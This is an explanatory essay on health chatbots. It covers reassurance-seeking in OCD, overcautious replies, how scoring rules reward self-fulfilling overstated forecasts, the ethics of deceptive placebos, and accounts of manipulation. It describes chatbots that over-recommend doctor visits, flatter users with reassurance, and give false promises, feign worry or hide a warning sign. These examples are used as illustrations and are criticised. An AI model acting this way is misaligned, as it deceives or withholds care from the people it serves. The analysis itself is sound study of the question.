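A chatbot will answer the same question at any hour, long after friends and doctors have tired of it. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) examined more than 25 posts in an online OCD forum that mentioned compulsions involving AI. People used chatbots to get reassurance, to confess and to make decisions. Many recognized what they were doing and asked how to stop. One person had started taking their questions to ChatGPT instead of friends, and suspected that "my friends think I'm better since I stopped annoying them". Another said that AI answers appearing automatically in web searches had drawn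 them into new obsessions.

Approval ratings would make this worse, because the relief comes immediately, before the harm. If the man with the cyclist worry asks once a day in January and ten times a day by March, the chatbot has ten times as many chances to get a thumbs-up. Each rating may accurately reflect how he feels at that moment, but a company that looked only at ratings and use would count him as one of its most satisfied customers.

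Similar patterns appear in other anxiety disorders. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s with generalized anxiety and depression who came to rely on ChatGPT to write emails, interpret social situations, predict the future and make decisions. She became increasingly uncomfortable doing these things alone. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a first-person account of using ChatGPT during panic attacks over three years, warns that an agreeable, always-available chatbot can become a new place to seek reassurance and check symptoms.

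A single case and a few dozen forum posts can't show how common this is, or whether these people would otherwise have used a search engine in the same way. Clinicians may also be missing cases. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* points out that they still assess digital habits mostly with measures designed for an earlier internet, such as total screen time. Screen time may not reveal repeated questioning, since someone might ask a chatbot forty questions in less time than it takes to watch a film.

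Researchers have begun to build tests for excessive reassurance. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated users with OCD who repeatedly ask a chatbot to promise that something terrible won't happen. The test measures whether the chatbot keeps promising or gently limits its reassurance and encourages the user to tolerate some uncertainty.

### When replies are too cautious or too cold

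A developer could eliminate false reassurance by having the chatbot send everyone to a doctor. If 5 of 1,000 people with a headache had something dangerous, this policy would miss none of them and needlessly alarm the other 995. ChatGPT Health was similarly cautious about a simple sore throat, recommending a doctor's visit in 13 of 16 replies when it had only the patient's description. When it also had a negative strep test and a normal blood count, it correctly recommended staying at home every time. Its caution was therefore partly a response to missing information, but most people at home don't have test results.

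Needless warnings can also make people feel worse. In the sham electrical treatment experiment described earlier, the supposedly harmful settings raised pain more than the supposedly helpful ones lowered it. A chatbot that lists every serious cause of a headache could plausibly worsen the headache, though the experiment used conditioning as well as words. Some people react to online health information by searching for more and growing more worried, a pattern called cyberchondria. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* suggests that fluent but inconsistent chatbot answers could contribute to it, but says no one has yet established this.

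A cold manner also has drawbacks. Ibrahim's cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, but an accurate answer does little good if its tone puts the patient off asking again. Warmth from human carers increased relief from irritable bowel syndrome in the trials described earlier. Researchers have not shown that a chatbot's warmth does the same, so it is unclear how much relief patients would lose with a colder chatbot.

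The right amount of reassurance also depends on who is asking. Someone who asks for the first time whether a racing heart is dangerous needs a clear answer, including the warning signs that call for urgent care, but someone with panic disorder who has asked every night for a month may need help to stop asking. A chatbot can distinguish between them only if it has access to earlier conversations, but in Bhattacharjee's tests personal information made chatbots more likely to agree when they shouldn't. A chatbot that limits reassurance must also detect when the symptoms change, because even the person who asks every night may develop a heart problem.

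## Honest predictions that help make themselves true

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a breathing exercise will ease their panic attacks is asking for a forecast. Unlike a weather forecast, the answer may change the outcome, because a person who is told to expect relief may become more likely to feel it. Saying "This will probably help you" can therefore make the statement a little truer. This makes an accurate answer hard to define, since the chance of relief depends partly on what chance the chatbot gives.

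### Finding the honest figure

Let e be the chance of recovery that a person hears and believes, and let f(e) be their actual chance once they believe it. A forecast is honest if e = f(e), and its overstatement is e − f(e).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient's chance of recovery is f(e) = 0.4 + 0.3e, where e is the chance the patient expects. Someone who expects nothing has a 40% chance of recovering, and complete confidence adds 30 percentage points. An honest prediction must match the recovery rate it produces, so e = 0.4 + 0.3e, which gives e ≈ 0.571. If the chatbot tells 1,000 people that they have a 57.1% chance and they believe it, about 571 will recover.

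| Chance the person hears and believes | Chance they then have | Overstatement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.520 | −0.120 | 0.2640 |
| 0.571 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.2449 |
| 0.625 | 0.5875 | 0.0375 | 0.2438 |
| 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.2560 |
| 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.3000 |

The first row shows that a cautious prediction can also be inaccurate. If a chatbot quoted the 40% recovery rate of people without hope, that figure would be too low for anyone who believed it, because believing in even a 40% chance gives a person some hope. An honest figure therefore includes the benefit of hearing it.

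Promising certain recovery raises the recovery rate to 70%, 13 points higher than with an honest prediction, but it overstates the chance by 30 points. The weaker the effect of belief, the less recovery each point of overstatement adds. If f(e) were 0.5 + 0.1e, the honest prediction would be 55.6%, and promising certainty would add only 4 points of recovery while overstating the chance by 40.

The weaker curve may be more accurate for many symptoms. The Cochrane review's standardized mean difference of 0.26 for self-rated outcomes would raise a recovery rate from 50% to about 60% if symptom scores follow a bell curve. A slope of 0.3 would produce that increase only if the placebo raised people's belief by about a third of the whole scale.

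### Why accuracy scoring rewards overstatement

A developer might hope to get honest forecasts by penalizing inaccurate ones. A common penalty is squared error. If the outcome counts as 1 when the person recovers and 0 when they don't, the penalty is (outcome − e)². Its average is:

average penalty = f(e) × (1 − e)² + (1 − f(e)) × e²

= f(e) − 2e × f(e) + e²

= 0.4 − 0.5e + 0.4e²

This is lowest at e = 0.625, where its slope, −0.5 + 0.8e, is zero. The true chance is then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.5875, so the forecaster with the best score overstates the chance by nearly 4 percentage points.

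Rearranging the formula shows why:

average penalty = (e − f(e))² + f(e) × (1 − f(e))

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the actual chance of recovery. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when the chance of recovery is 50%. Exaggerating slightly above the honest figure adds little to the first part, because the square of a small gap is tiny. It reduces the second part by more, because it moves the chance of recovery further from 50%. Raising the forecast from 0.571 to 0.625 adds 0.0014 to the first part and takes 0.0026 off the second.

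Accuracy scoring can also reward predictions that are too pessimistic. Suppose a patient told that their chance of recovery is e has a true chance of f(e) = 0.3 + 0.3e. The honest prediction is 0.429, but a forecaster gets the best score by saying 0.375, which makes the true chance 0.4125. The scoring favors whichever outcome is already more likely, so it would lead a forecaster to encourage people who will probably recover and discourage those who probably won't.

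Both curves come from putting numbers into a biased-coin example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A *performative prediction* is one that changes what it predicts. It may make itself true or wrong, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Perdomo and colleagues distinguish "performatively stable" predictions, which here means honest ones, from "performatively optimal" predictions, which score best once their own influence counts.

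Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper, but only when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes no such effect, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

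*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, when a forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where only one forecast is honest and another scores better. If the curve relating the outcome's probability to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is 0 or 100%. With squared error, a forecast between those extremes can be both honest and best-scoring only if it is exactly 50% or if small changes to it would not affect the outcome's probability.

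Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, the forecast that scores best in the first example is about 0.621, close to the earlier 0.625. For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one. But these rules make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might forecast badly where accuracy matters less. With three or more outcomes, such as better, unchanged and worse, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes, in a model that also includes audits.

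The temptation to exaggerate is greater when belief has more influence on the outcome. If f(e) = 0.25 + 0.6e, the honest prediction is 62.5%, but a forecaster gets the lowest expected squared error by predicting 100%, even though the true chance is then 85%.

Another way to reach honest figures is to stop giving the forecaster credit for its influence. Suppose a program first tells people they are certain to recover, and 70% do. It then tells the next group their chance is 70%, and 61% recover. It tells the third group 61%, and 58.3% recover. Each round brings the forecast closer to 57.1%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that such retraining settles on a stable forecast if outcomes do not respond too strongly to predictions and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape. A program that tries different figures on people and keeps whichever scores best would settle on 62.5% instead. Both programs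 learn from the same patients and are judged only on accuracy, but only the second is rewarded for influencing the outcomes it predicts.

### When several figures are honest

If f is continuous, at least one honest figure exists. The chance of recovery can't be below 0 when e is 0 or above 1 when e is 1, so the chance must equal e at some value from 0 to 1. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions could make a public forecast wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to show that accurate forecasts could exist.

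The gentle curve in the first example has only one honest figure. A steeper curve can have several, as in Oesterheld's example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, which makes a run likelier. The chance of a run is:

f(e) = e − 1.5 × (e − 0.1) × (e − 0.6) × (e − 0.9)

The last term is zero when e is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three forecasts are honest. Suppose the same curve described recovery from a fear of riding buses, because people who expect to fail never get on a bus and people who expect to succeed keep practicing. A chatbot could tell everyone that their chance of recovery was 10%, or that it was 90%, and either forecast would turn out to be accurate.

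Accuracy gives no reason to choose the hopeful figure. The average squared error is 0.09 whether the chatbot says 10% or 90%, and 0.24 if it says 60%. Perdomo proves more generally that developers can always find forecasts that match outcomes, however people react to them, but that some of these forecasts are very poor and explain none of the differences between people's outcomes.

When two forecasts would both be accurate, it would be perverse for the chatbot to choose the one that leaves most people afraid of buses. But "you have a 90% chance" can still mislead, because the listener will probably take it as a fact about their condition when it is partly a result of the chatbot's choice of forecast. It would be more complete to say that people have about a 90% chance if they expect to succeed and about a 10% chance if they expect to fail. This is true whatever the listener goes on to believe,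 and it explains why confidence helps.

The hopeful figure is also risky if people don't fully believe it. Someone who hears 90% but believes the chance is only 50% has a 47.6% chance on this curve, so the chatbot has overstated by more than 42 points. On the gentle curve, someone who hears 57% but believes 40% still has a 52% chance, so the overstatement is only about 5 points.

For most symptoms, it is probably rare for more than one prediction to be honest, meaning that it would prove accurate if the patient believed it. That would require a range in which raising a patient's expected chance of recovery by 10 percentage points raises the actual chance by more than 10 points, and average placebo effects are much too small to suggest this. An effect that large is more plausible when belief determines whether someone tries the treatment at all.

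### Believing ahead of the evidence

The philosopher William James thought it was sometimes acceptable to believe something before having evidence for it. His best-known example is a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap, which is more likely to succeed if he is confident. "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself," James wrote, in a passage quoted in *Self-Verifying Beliefs (James)* (Lee, 2003). A climber who doubts he can make the leap will also be right, but will not survive.

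Pessimistic beliefs can come true in the same way. One of the Gifford Lectures describes a man who can't walk across a plank over a river because he believes he can't, although he has just watched his companions do it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* gives the example of an insomniac who stays awake because he believes he won't fall asleep.

James defended his view in *The Will to Believe*, a lecture reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*. He was answering W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. James argued that where faith in a fact can help create the fact, a rule against believing before the evidence is sufficient is irrational. But he limited this to truths that depend on our own actions, and said that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth".

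This limit applies well to medicine. In the asthma trial, placebos relieved breathlessness without opening the airways. So f is flat or nearly flat for lung function, and a hopeful forecast about it is accurate only if it would have been accurate even if no one had told the patient. Caporuscio makes a similar distinction in *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, a commentary on psychedelic therapy, arguing that beliefs patients form about themselves can become self-fulfilling but new beliefs about the external world cannot.

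The philosopher David Velleman used the term *epistemic freedom* for the position of someone whose prediction is self-fulfilling. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that such a person can correctly affirm either of two contradictory predictions. *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill, 2016) discusses a standard example, in which an eccentric millionaire offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Assuming you have no other way to become one, you will be right whether or not you believe it. Velleman argued that rules of evidence exist to help people reach the truth, so there is no reason for them to forbid a belief that would be true once formed.

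Critics reply that evidence must come before belief. While you are deciding, they say, you don't yet believe that you will be a millionaire, so you have no evidence that the money is coming, and the belief can't justify itself. Antill thinks the critics are wrong to count your present lack of belief as evidence that you won't be rich, when you are still deciding whether to believe that you will be. On his account, the evidence can't settle the matter either way.

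But Antill also rejects Velleman's argument. In *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018), he distinguishes ending up with a true belief from finding out what is true. Someone who knows that any answer will turn out right is guaranteed a true belief, but hasn't thereby found out what is true. In the earlier work, he proposes that people facing a fully self-fulfilling belief should believe whatever would be best if true, because they are in effect deciding what will happen.

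Little of this applies to most symptoms, as the equation e = f(e) shows. In the millionaire's offer, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so there are two honest figures to choose between. For a patient whose chances follow 0.4 + 0.3e, the only honest figure is about 57%, so even a patient who accepts James's argument in full has no grounds to believe 90%. Antill himself excludes most beliefs about recovery from his definition, because they only make recovery more likely.

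These philosophers were also writing about people who choose their own beliefs. James claimed "the right to choose my own form of risk", and his climber bears the consequences of the leap, whereas a chatbot that picks a hopeful figure is choosing a risk for someone else.

### Where the equation falls short

The model assumes that everyone has the same curve. Suppose half of patients follow 0.4 + 0.1e and the other half follow 0.4 + 0.5e. The average curve is still 0.4 + 0.3e, so a forecast of 57.1% is right on average. But after hearing it, the first half have a 45.7% chance and the second half have a 68.6% chance. The honest figures would be 44.4% for the first half and 80% for the second, and a chatbot could give them only if it could tell the two groups apart.

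Responses to placebos seem to vary in this way. *Parkinson's disease*, a brain-imaging study, reports that about 16% of patients who take placebo pills in trials for the disease show lasting improvement in their movement scores, compared with 42% after sham surgery. The study also found that activity in one brain network before treatment predicted who would respond. These are placebo responses, not placebo effects. Few people who ask a chatbot for advice will have had a brain scan that could be used to predict their response.

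Researchers also rarely measure f. *Placebos as a Source of Agency* reports that in depression trials, more people respond to placebos when the chance of getting a real treatment is higher. This suggests that f slopes upward, but trials with more treatment groups, where that chance is higher, may differ in other ways too.

Researchers can't estimate the missing curve from ordinary medical records. If a clinic tells every patient that they have a 57% chance of recovery and 57% recover, the forecast may have influenced the outcome or had no effect. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) makes this point about medical predictions in general. Doctors usually learn from the difference between a prediction and the outcome, but there is no difference to learn from when a prediction is self-fulfilling. To measure f, researchers would have to randomly vary what patients are told,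 which means giving some of them figures that may be wrong.

The model also assumes that people believe exactly what they hear. Suppose a skeptic initially expects a 30% chance and moves halfway toward whatever figure the chatbot gives. On the original curve, the honest forecast for this person is 52.4%, which leaves them expecting 41.2%. The accurate forecast therefore depends partly on how much the listener trusts the chatbot. Chiffi and Zanotti (2016), in *Knowledge and Belief in Placebo Effect*, question whether placebo beliefs are simply self-fulfilling when more than one person is involved, since beliefs about other people's beliefs also matter.

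Old expectations can also persist despite new information. The University of Amsterdam's *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018) describes research in which expectations changed how much pain people felt and what they learned from it. Someone who expects a treatment to fail may feel less relief and learn less from any relief they get, so a single hopeful sentence from a chatbot may have little effect.

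In *Placebo*, Justman (2012) argues that people exaggerate the resemblance between placebo effects and self-fulfilling prophecies. He warns that the idea of doctors making their words come true is a half-truth with its own risks and drawbacks. One likely drawback is a loss of trust. On the original curve, 30% of people who are promised certain recovery will not recover. If they then halve any chance of recovery the chatbot forecasts, a forecast of 57.1% for their next treatment will lead them to expect 28.6%, and their actual chance will be 48.6% instead of 57.1%.

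That is an average loss of about 2.6 points per later treatment across everyone who heard the promise. The promise added 12.9 points only once, so the gain is gone after five more treatments. The loss of trust in this example is a guess, and a smaller loss would take longer to cancel the benefit. But many people consult the same chatbot about one problem after another, so an early disappointment can affect many later treatments.

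## When reassurance is legitimate and when it is manipulation

A false promise can reduce patients' later relief by more than it adds now. Many doctors and ethicists would object to it even if it always helped, because it takes a decision away from the patient. Doctors have long had this argument about placebos. In 1907 the physician Richard Cabot wrote that "every placebo is a lie" and that patients eventually find out.

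### The medical rule on placebos

The American Medical Association (AMA) allows doctors to use placebos only if the patient agrees in general terms to receive one, though the doctor need not reveal when. For instance, a doctor comparing several drugs for one patient could explain that one of the next few bottles will contain a placebo. Doctors may not give placebos merely to placate difficult patients. The AMA instead recommends reassurance and encouragement, which it believes can have a similar effect.

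Reassurance is most of what a chatbot can offer, but the AMA's placebo rule sets no standard for how accurate reassurance must be. Another AMA rule partly addresses this by barring doctors from withholding relevant information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient can't make a decision.

Many doctors are less open than these rules require. *Is honesty the best policy when giving placebos to patients?* (O'Reilly, 2012) reports a survey of US doctors about treatments, such as vitamins, that they recommended mainly to raise patients' expectations. Only 5% called such a treatment a placebo, while 68% described it as a medicine that might help but is not typically used for the condition.

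Pugh (2014), in *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, discusses a British survey in which about 82% of family doctors considered deceptive placebos unacceptable. Yet around half of those who had used placebos told patients something like "this therapy has helped many other patients". Pugh points out that this can be true and still deceive, because patients will assume that something in the treatment itself helped the others, and the doctor deliberately says nothing to correct them. A chatbot could make the same true statement about almost any exercise.

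The main objection to deceptive placebos is that they undermine patients' autonomy. A patient who thinks a sugar pill is a drug can't properly judge whether to take it, pay for it or look for something else. Deception also endangers trust. O’Reilly quotes two AMA ethicists who accepted that a hidden placebo might work slightly better in the short term, but argued that doctors and patients depend on honesty over the long run. *Placebos as a Source of Agency* quotes Golomb's broader warning that a policy of deceiving patients could discredit the advice of all doctors, even those who never deceive anyone.

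### The case for some deceptive placebos

In *The Ethical Placebo*, the philosopher Bennett Foddy accepts that doctors who prescribe placebos in the usual way deceive their patients, but argues that this deception is sometimes acceptable. He imagines a doctor, Susan, whose patient John has a viral eye infection that will clear up by itself. She gives him salt water drops and sincerely tells him that they won't reduce the redness but will ease the discomfort. John correctly expects the drops to make him feel better, but wrongly believes that they work like other eye drops. Foddy considers the deception acceptable because John needs the false belief to get the relief he came for.

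He attaches strict conditions:

- No other treatment exists that a reasonable patient might choose.
- The doctor promises relief from symptoms only, so that the patient will return if the illness gets worse.
- The placebo won't hide symptoms that the doctor needs for a diagnosis.
- The deception serves the patient's own goals and not the doctor's convenience.
- If the patient asks what the treatment is, the doctor admits the truth, because a second deception would protect only the doctor.

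Pugh defends a similar view with a story like the one about James's climber. Becky is running from a beast and must jump a five-meter ravine. She can make it only if she thinks the gap is four meters. Her friend Jim tells her it is four, and she survives. Pugh argues that the lie does not undermine her autonomy, because without it she could not have achieved a goal she would value more than knowing the ravine's width.

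Hester and Talisse object that patients may value the truth more than relief. Pugh replies that when a placebo is the only treatment, the doctor has to guess the patient's priorities either way, since telling the truth also assumes something about what the patient wants. This reply fits Jim's situation better than a doctor's, because a doctor usually has time to ask. But as Pugh acknowledges, asking every patient in advance for permission to deceive them has a drawback, because patients who know that any treatment might be a placebo may expect less from all of them, including the real ones.

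The philosopher Anne Barnhill takes a more qualified position. In *What It Takes to Defend Deceptive Placebo Use* (2011), she wrote that defenders should try to show that deceptive placebos are compatible with informed consent. According to O'Reilly, she later criticized the AMA for neglecting a large gray area, which includes cases where a doctor expects acupuncture to help but doesn't know whether it is more than a placebo.

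Shane Glackin proposed that doctors could offer "a pill which I believe can help" without mentioning that it is inert, which he compared to leaving out the chemical details of a drug. Barnhill and Miller (2015), in *The ethics of placebo treatments in clinical practice*, replied that this would typically deceive patients and would not secure informed consent. They seem to be right, since learning that a pill contains no drug would change many patients' minds about taking it, while learning a drug's formula would change few.

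The Incidental Economist's *Placebos, deception, and cost-effectiveness* argues that a doctor who wants the largest placebo effect has to overstate the treatment's benefit, which prevents the patient from judging whether it is worth the price.

The weakest part of the defense is the claim that deception is necessary. *Placebos as a Source of Agency* notes that Foddy's own examples may not require it, since they include irritable bowel syndrome, which open-label placebos seem to help. In 2011 he could fairly answer that researchers had no good comparison of open and deceptive placebos. The irritable bowel trial described earlier has since come closer to one, but its researchers told nobody an outright lie. For anxiety, though, the defense fails by Foddy's own first condition, which rules out a fake course of therapy because a reasonable patient could choose a tested one.

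### Side effects and the choice not to hear about them

Honesty about harms is harder, because a true warning can make people feel worse. *Unethical informed consent caused by overlooking poorly measured nocebo effects* (Howick, 2020) reports that 6.51% of people in placebo groups had an adverse event, compared with 4.25% of people in untreated groups. The difference of 2.26 percentage points is the nocebo effect. The paper also describes a heart-drug trial in which researchers warned half the patients about stomach problems. Six times as many warned patients as unwarned patients dropped out with minor stomach complaints. Warnings don't always have this effect. The review *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* reports that men reported a sexual side effect more often when doctors had mentioned it, but that harsher warnings about acupuncture did not clearly increase complaints among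 people with back pain.

One response is to keep the information and change the wording. Blease suggests that a generative AI could consistently tell patients that 80% of people have no side effects, instead of telling them that 20% do. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) reports an online study of this kind of framing with 244 people. Positive framing lowered the risk of side effects that participants expected for themselves with three of four imaginary medicines.

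Researchers gave 179 volunteers a dummy painkilling cream and warned them about itching in one of four ways. Only 11% itched, and the wording made no detectable difference to symptoms. In a further experiment, people who heard a warning itched no more than people who heard none. The cream was therefore a poor test of wording, because there was no nocebo effect for better wording to prevent.

*Influencing Side-Effects to Medicinal Treatments*, a review of mostly weak studies, found that leaving information out reduced side effects more consistently than any other brief method. In *To tell the truth, the whole truth, may do patients harm*, Wells and Kaptchuk proposed that doctors adapt the list of side effects to the patient and the diagnosis. Doctors would tell patients prone to nocebo effects only about symptoms specific to the drug, leaving out vague ones such as dizziness.

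Bromwich, in *Plenty to Worry About*, objects that this takes control of the patient's decision, since vague symptoms are a common reason for stopping a drug. Anxious patients are also the most likely to look up what the doctor left out, and may then stop trusting the doctor. Howick defends omission with an example from his time as a competitive rower, when a doctor prescribed him diclofenac for an injured rib without mentioning its risks, which include a fatal heart attack. He believes telling him would have been unethical. He came to no harm, but the doctor could not have been sure of that beforehand, and many patients would want to know about a small risk of death.

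Asking the patient first avoids most of this conflict. Under *authorized concealment*, the patient learns that expecting side effects can produce them, and then chooses whether to hear about the minor ones. *The Nocebo Effect* limits concealment to mild, temporary side effects. Doctors must still disclose severe or lasting ones, whatever the patient prefers.

Some patients would welcome the choice not to hear about every side effect. Nestoriuc, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Informing About the Nocebo Effect Affects Patients’ Need for Information About Antidepressants*, randomly assigned 97 people taking antidepressants to read about either the nocebo effect or the history of the drugs. Those who read about the nocebo effect had less desire for full information on side effects, and more of them saw a benefit in not hearing about every one. The study measured preferences, not symptoms, and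 about four in five participants had also looked for information online. A chatbot could easily offer everyone this choice and remember the answer, provided it can tell a minor side effect from a warning sign.

### Accounts of manipulation

Someone can also wrongly influence a patient without hiding anything about the treatment, for example by making the patient feel guilty. Philosophers usually call this manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do what they weren't initially inclined to do. Good advice does that too, so the hard part is identifying what else manipulation involves.

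One answer is that manipulators bypass reason. They influence people by means other than giving them reasons to weigh, as a shop does when it puts sweets at a child's eye level. Critics have found cases of manipulation that don't fit. A politician may quote the Bible so that religious voters will take him for one of their own. He isn't bypassing their reasoning, because he relies on them to draw that conclusion.

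*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) argues that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they apply this to information technology that covertly targets and exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. But some manipulation is easy to see, such as the constant nagging and threats to sulk that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes among its examples.

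Noggle describes manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. A man who makes his sister feel guilty is manipulating her if he knows she did nothing wrong, but not if he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty.

Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account fails in important cases. He says the fault lies in choosing a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons.

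Trickery and indifference are hard to establish in software, which may not have standards or care about anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) therefore considers four features that researchers can look for: whether training gives the system an incentive to change people, whether the system behaves as though it intends the change, whether it does so covertly, and whether harm results. The paper calls a system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing such an incentive intentionally and covertly. Harm affects how bad the manipulation is but is not part of the definition.

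### Six messages about an anxiety course

Suppose a woman with panic attacks asks a chatbot about an eight-week online course. The company behind the chatbot sells the course by monthly subscription. The table applies each account to six things the chatbot might do. The figures are invented.

| What the chatbot does | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Indifference | Carroll's criteria |
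|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Half of people who take the course improve a lot, compared with a quarter on a waitlist." | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Nine in ten people don't feel more anxious in the first week." | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| "Lighting a candle before each lesson has no medical effect, but some people find a ritual calming. Would you like to try it?" | No | No | No | No | No |
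| "This will work for you." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I have worried about you all day." | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She mentions fainting on the stairs, and it ignores this to keep her calm. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts on the success rate assume that the company chose the figure to inform her. If it instead tested ten true statements and kept whichever sold the most subscriptions, using the figure would be manipulative under the indifference account, even though the figure is true. The success rate should also come from people who had been told it, because hearing it can change the outcome and an honest prediction has to include that effect.

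Offering her the candle is acceptable under all five accounts. The candle may calm her through habit rather than reasoning, but she can weigh the offer knowing exactly what it is. Open-label placebos are acceptable for the same reason, as long as the script that comes with them is accurate.

The accounts disagree most about positive framing. "Nine in ten people don't feel more anxious" and "one in ten do" contain the same information, so if she reacts differently to them, something other than reason explains the difference. Whether the influence is hidden depends on whether she knows that the chatbot chose the wording to calm her. Whether it is trickery depends on what the chatbot is trying to make her believe. In the online study by Kube and colleagues, people estimated their own risk as much higher than the figures they had just read, so a calming frame could make her belief more accurate.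 The chatbot can avoid the dispute by telling her both that one in ten people feel more anxious and that nine in ten don't.

The chatbot's promise that "this will work for you" gives her what looks like an excellent reason to start the course. She can reason well from it and still be misled, so the promise isn't manipulation on the bypassing account. The other accounts explain the problem better, because the chatbot conceals that it has no grounds for certainty and makes the promise for its effect on her.

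The message "I have worried about you all day" works mainly through guilt or affection. A well-meaning designer could be tempted to include it because it might bring a user back to a lesson that would help. Anyone who defends it for that reason would still have to explain why "You missed Tuesday's lesson, and it covers the exercise you asked about" wouldn't be enough.

Fainting on the stairs can be a sign of heart trouble, so the chatbot's silence about it is the most dangerous item in the table. Authorized concealment can't excuse the silence, because a patient can agree in advance not to be told about mild side effects but can't waive warnings about a possible emergency. The bypassing account also fails to cover this case, because the chatbot withholds a crucial fact without interfering with her reasoning. That account is a poor guide for chatbots because it rules out positive framing but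 not false promises or concealed warning signs.

### What is different about an AI

Human carers also express concern they don't feel, as the actor did in the icy-water experiment. But a nurse who claims to have worried about a patient all day could be telling the truth. An ordinary chatbot does nothing between a user's messages, so the same claim from it would be false even if it were conscious. "That sounds frightening" is safer because it describes only the user's situation.

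In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of Koko, an online service where people give each other emotional support, announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Human volunteers supervised the drafts. People rated these messages higher than those written by humans alone, and response times fell by half. Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt empty.

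Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without their consent. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that everyone had known about it. Blease sides with the critics, writing that the company misled users into thinking real people had written the replies and that it later apologized. The announcement was a series of tweets, not a study, so it is weak evidence about how much comfort people lost. Since an AI label lowers empathy ratings but has no proven effect on symptoms, hiding the AI may improve a company's reviews without giving its users more relief.

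Commercial interest makes concealment more suspect. A subscription business earns more when a user stays, whether or not it still helps her. A message that brings her back in week three might help her finish the course, but the same message in month nine might keep her paying after she has recovered. Foddy regards deception as coercive when it serves the deceiver's aims instead of the patient's, and the user usually can't tell whose aims a message serves. Doctors can also profit from repeat visits, but they have professional duties and can lose their licenses.

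Scale weakens the case for deception further. In a leading defense of deceptive placebos, Pugh argues that individual doctors may sometimes deceive a patient, but that health policy should perhaps forbid it, because patients who knew that policy allowed deception would begin to doubt every treatment. Unlike a doctor's exception for one patient, a chatbot's habits amount to a policy, since the same model answers millions of people, who can compare its replies and publish them. Pugh's defense therefore justifies little deception by chatbots.

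Personal data lets a chatbot adjust its influence to each user. The data may show that a woman lives alone, is most anxious at midnight and responds to guilt. Susser and colleagues argue that information technology makes manipulation easier and its effects potentially more debilitating. The simulated therapist described earlier shows that training can produce such targeting without anyone designing it. The same data also has honest uses, such as explaining why a particular exercise suits her.

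*Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence before claiming that a technology reduces autonomy. The woman might return to the course because of the chatbot's supposed worry and still be acting on a decision she had carefully made for herself. If so, the message is wrong mainly because it deceives her and uses her guilt to bring her back.

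### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, so regulators don't have to prove that anyone intended it. The article also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is involved.

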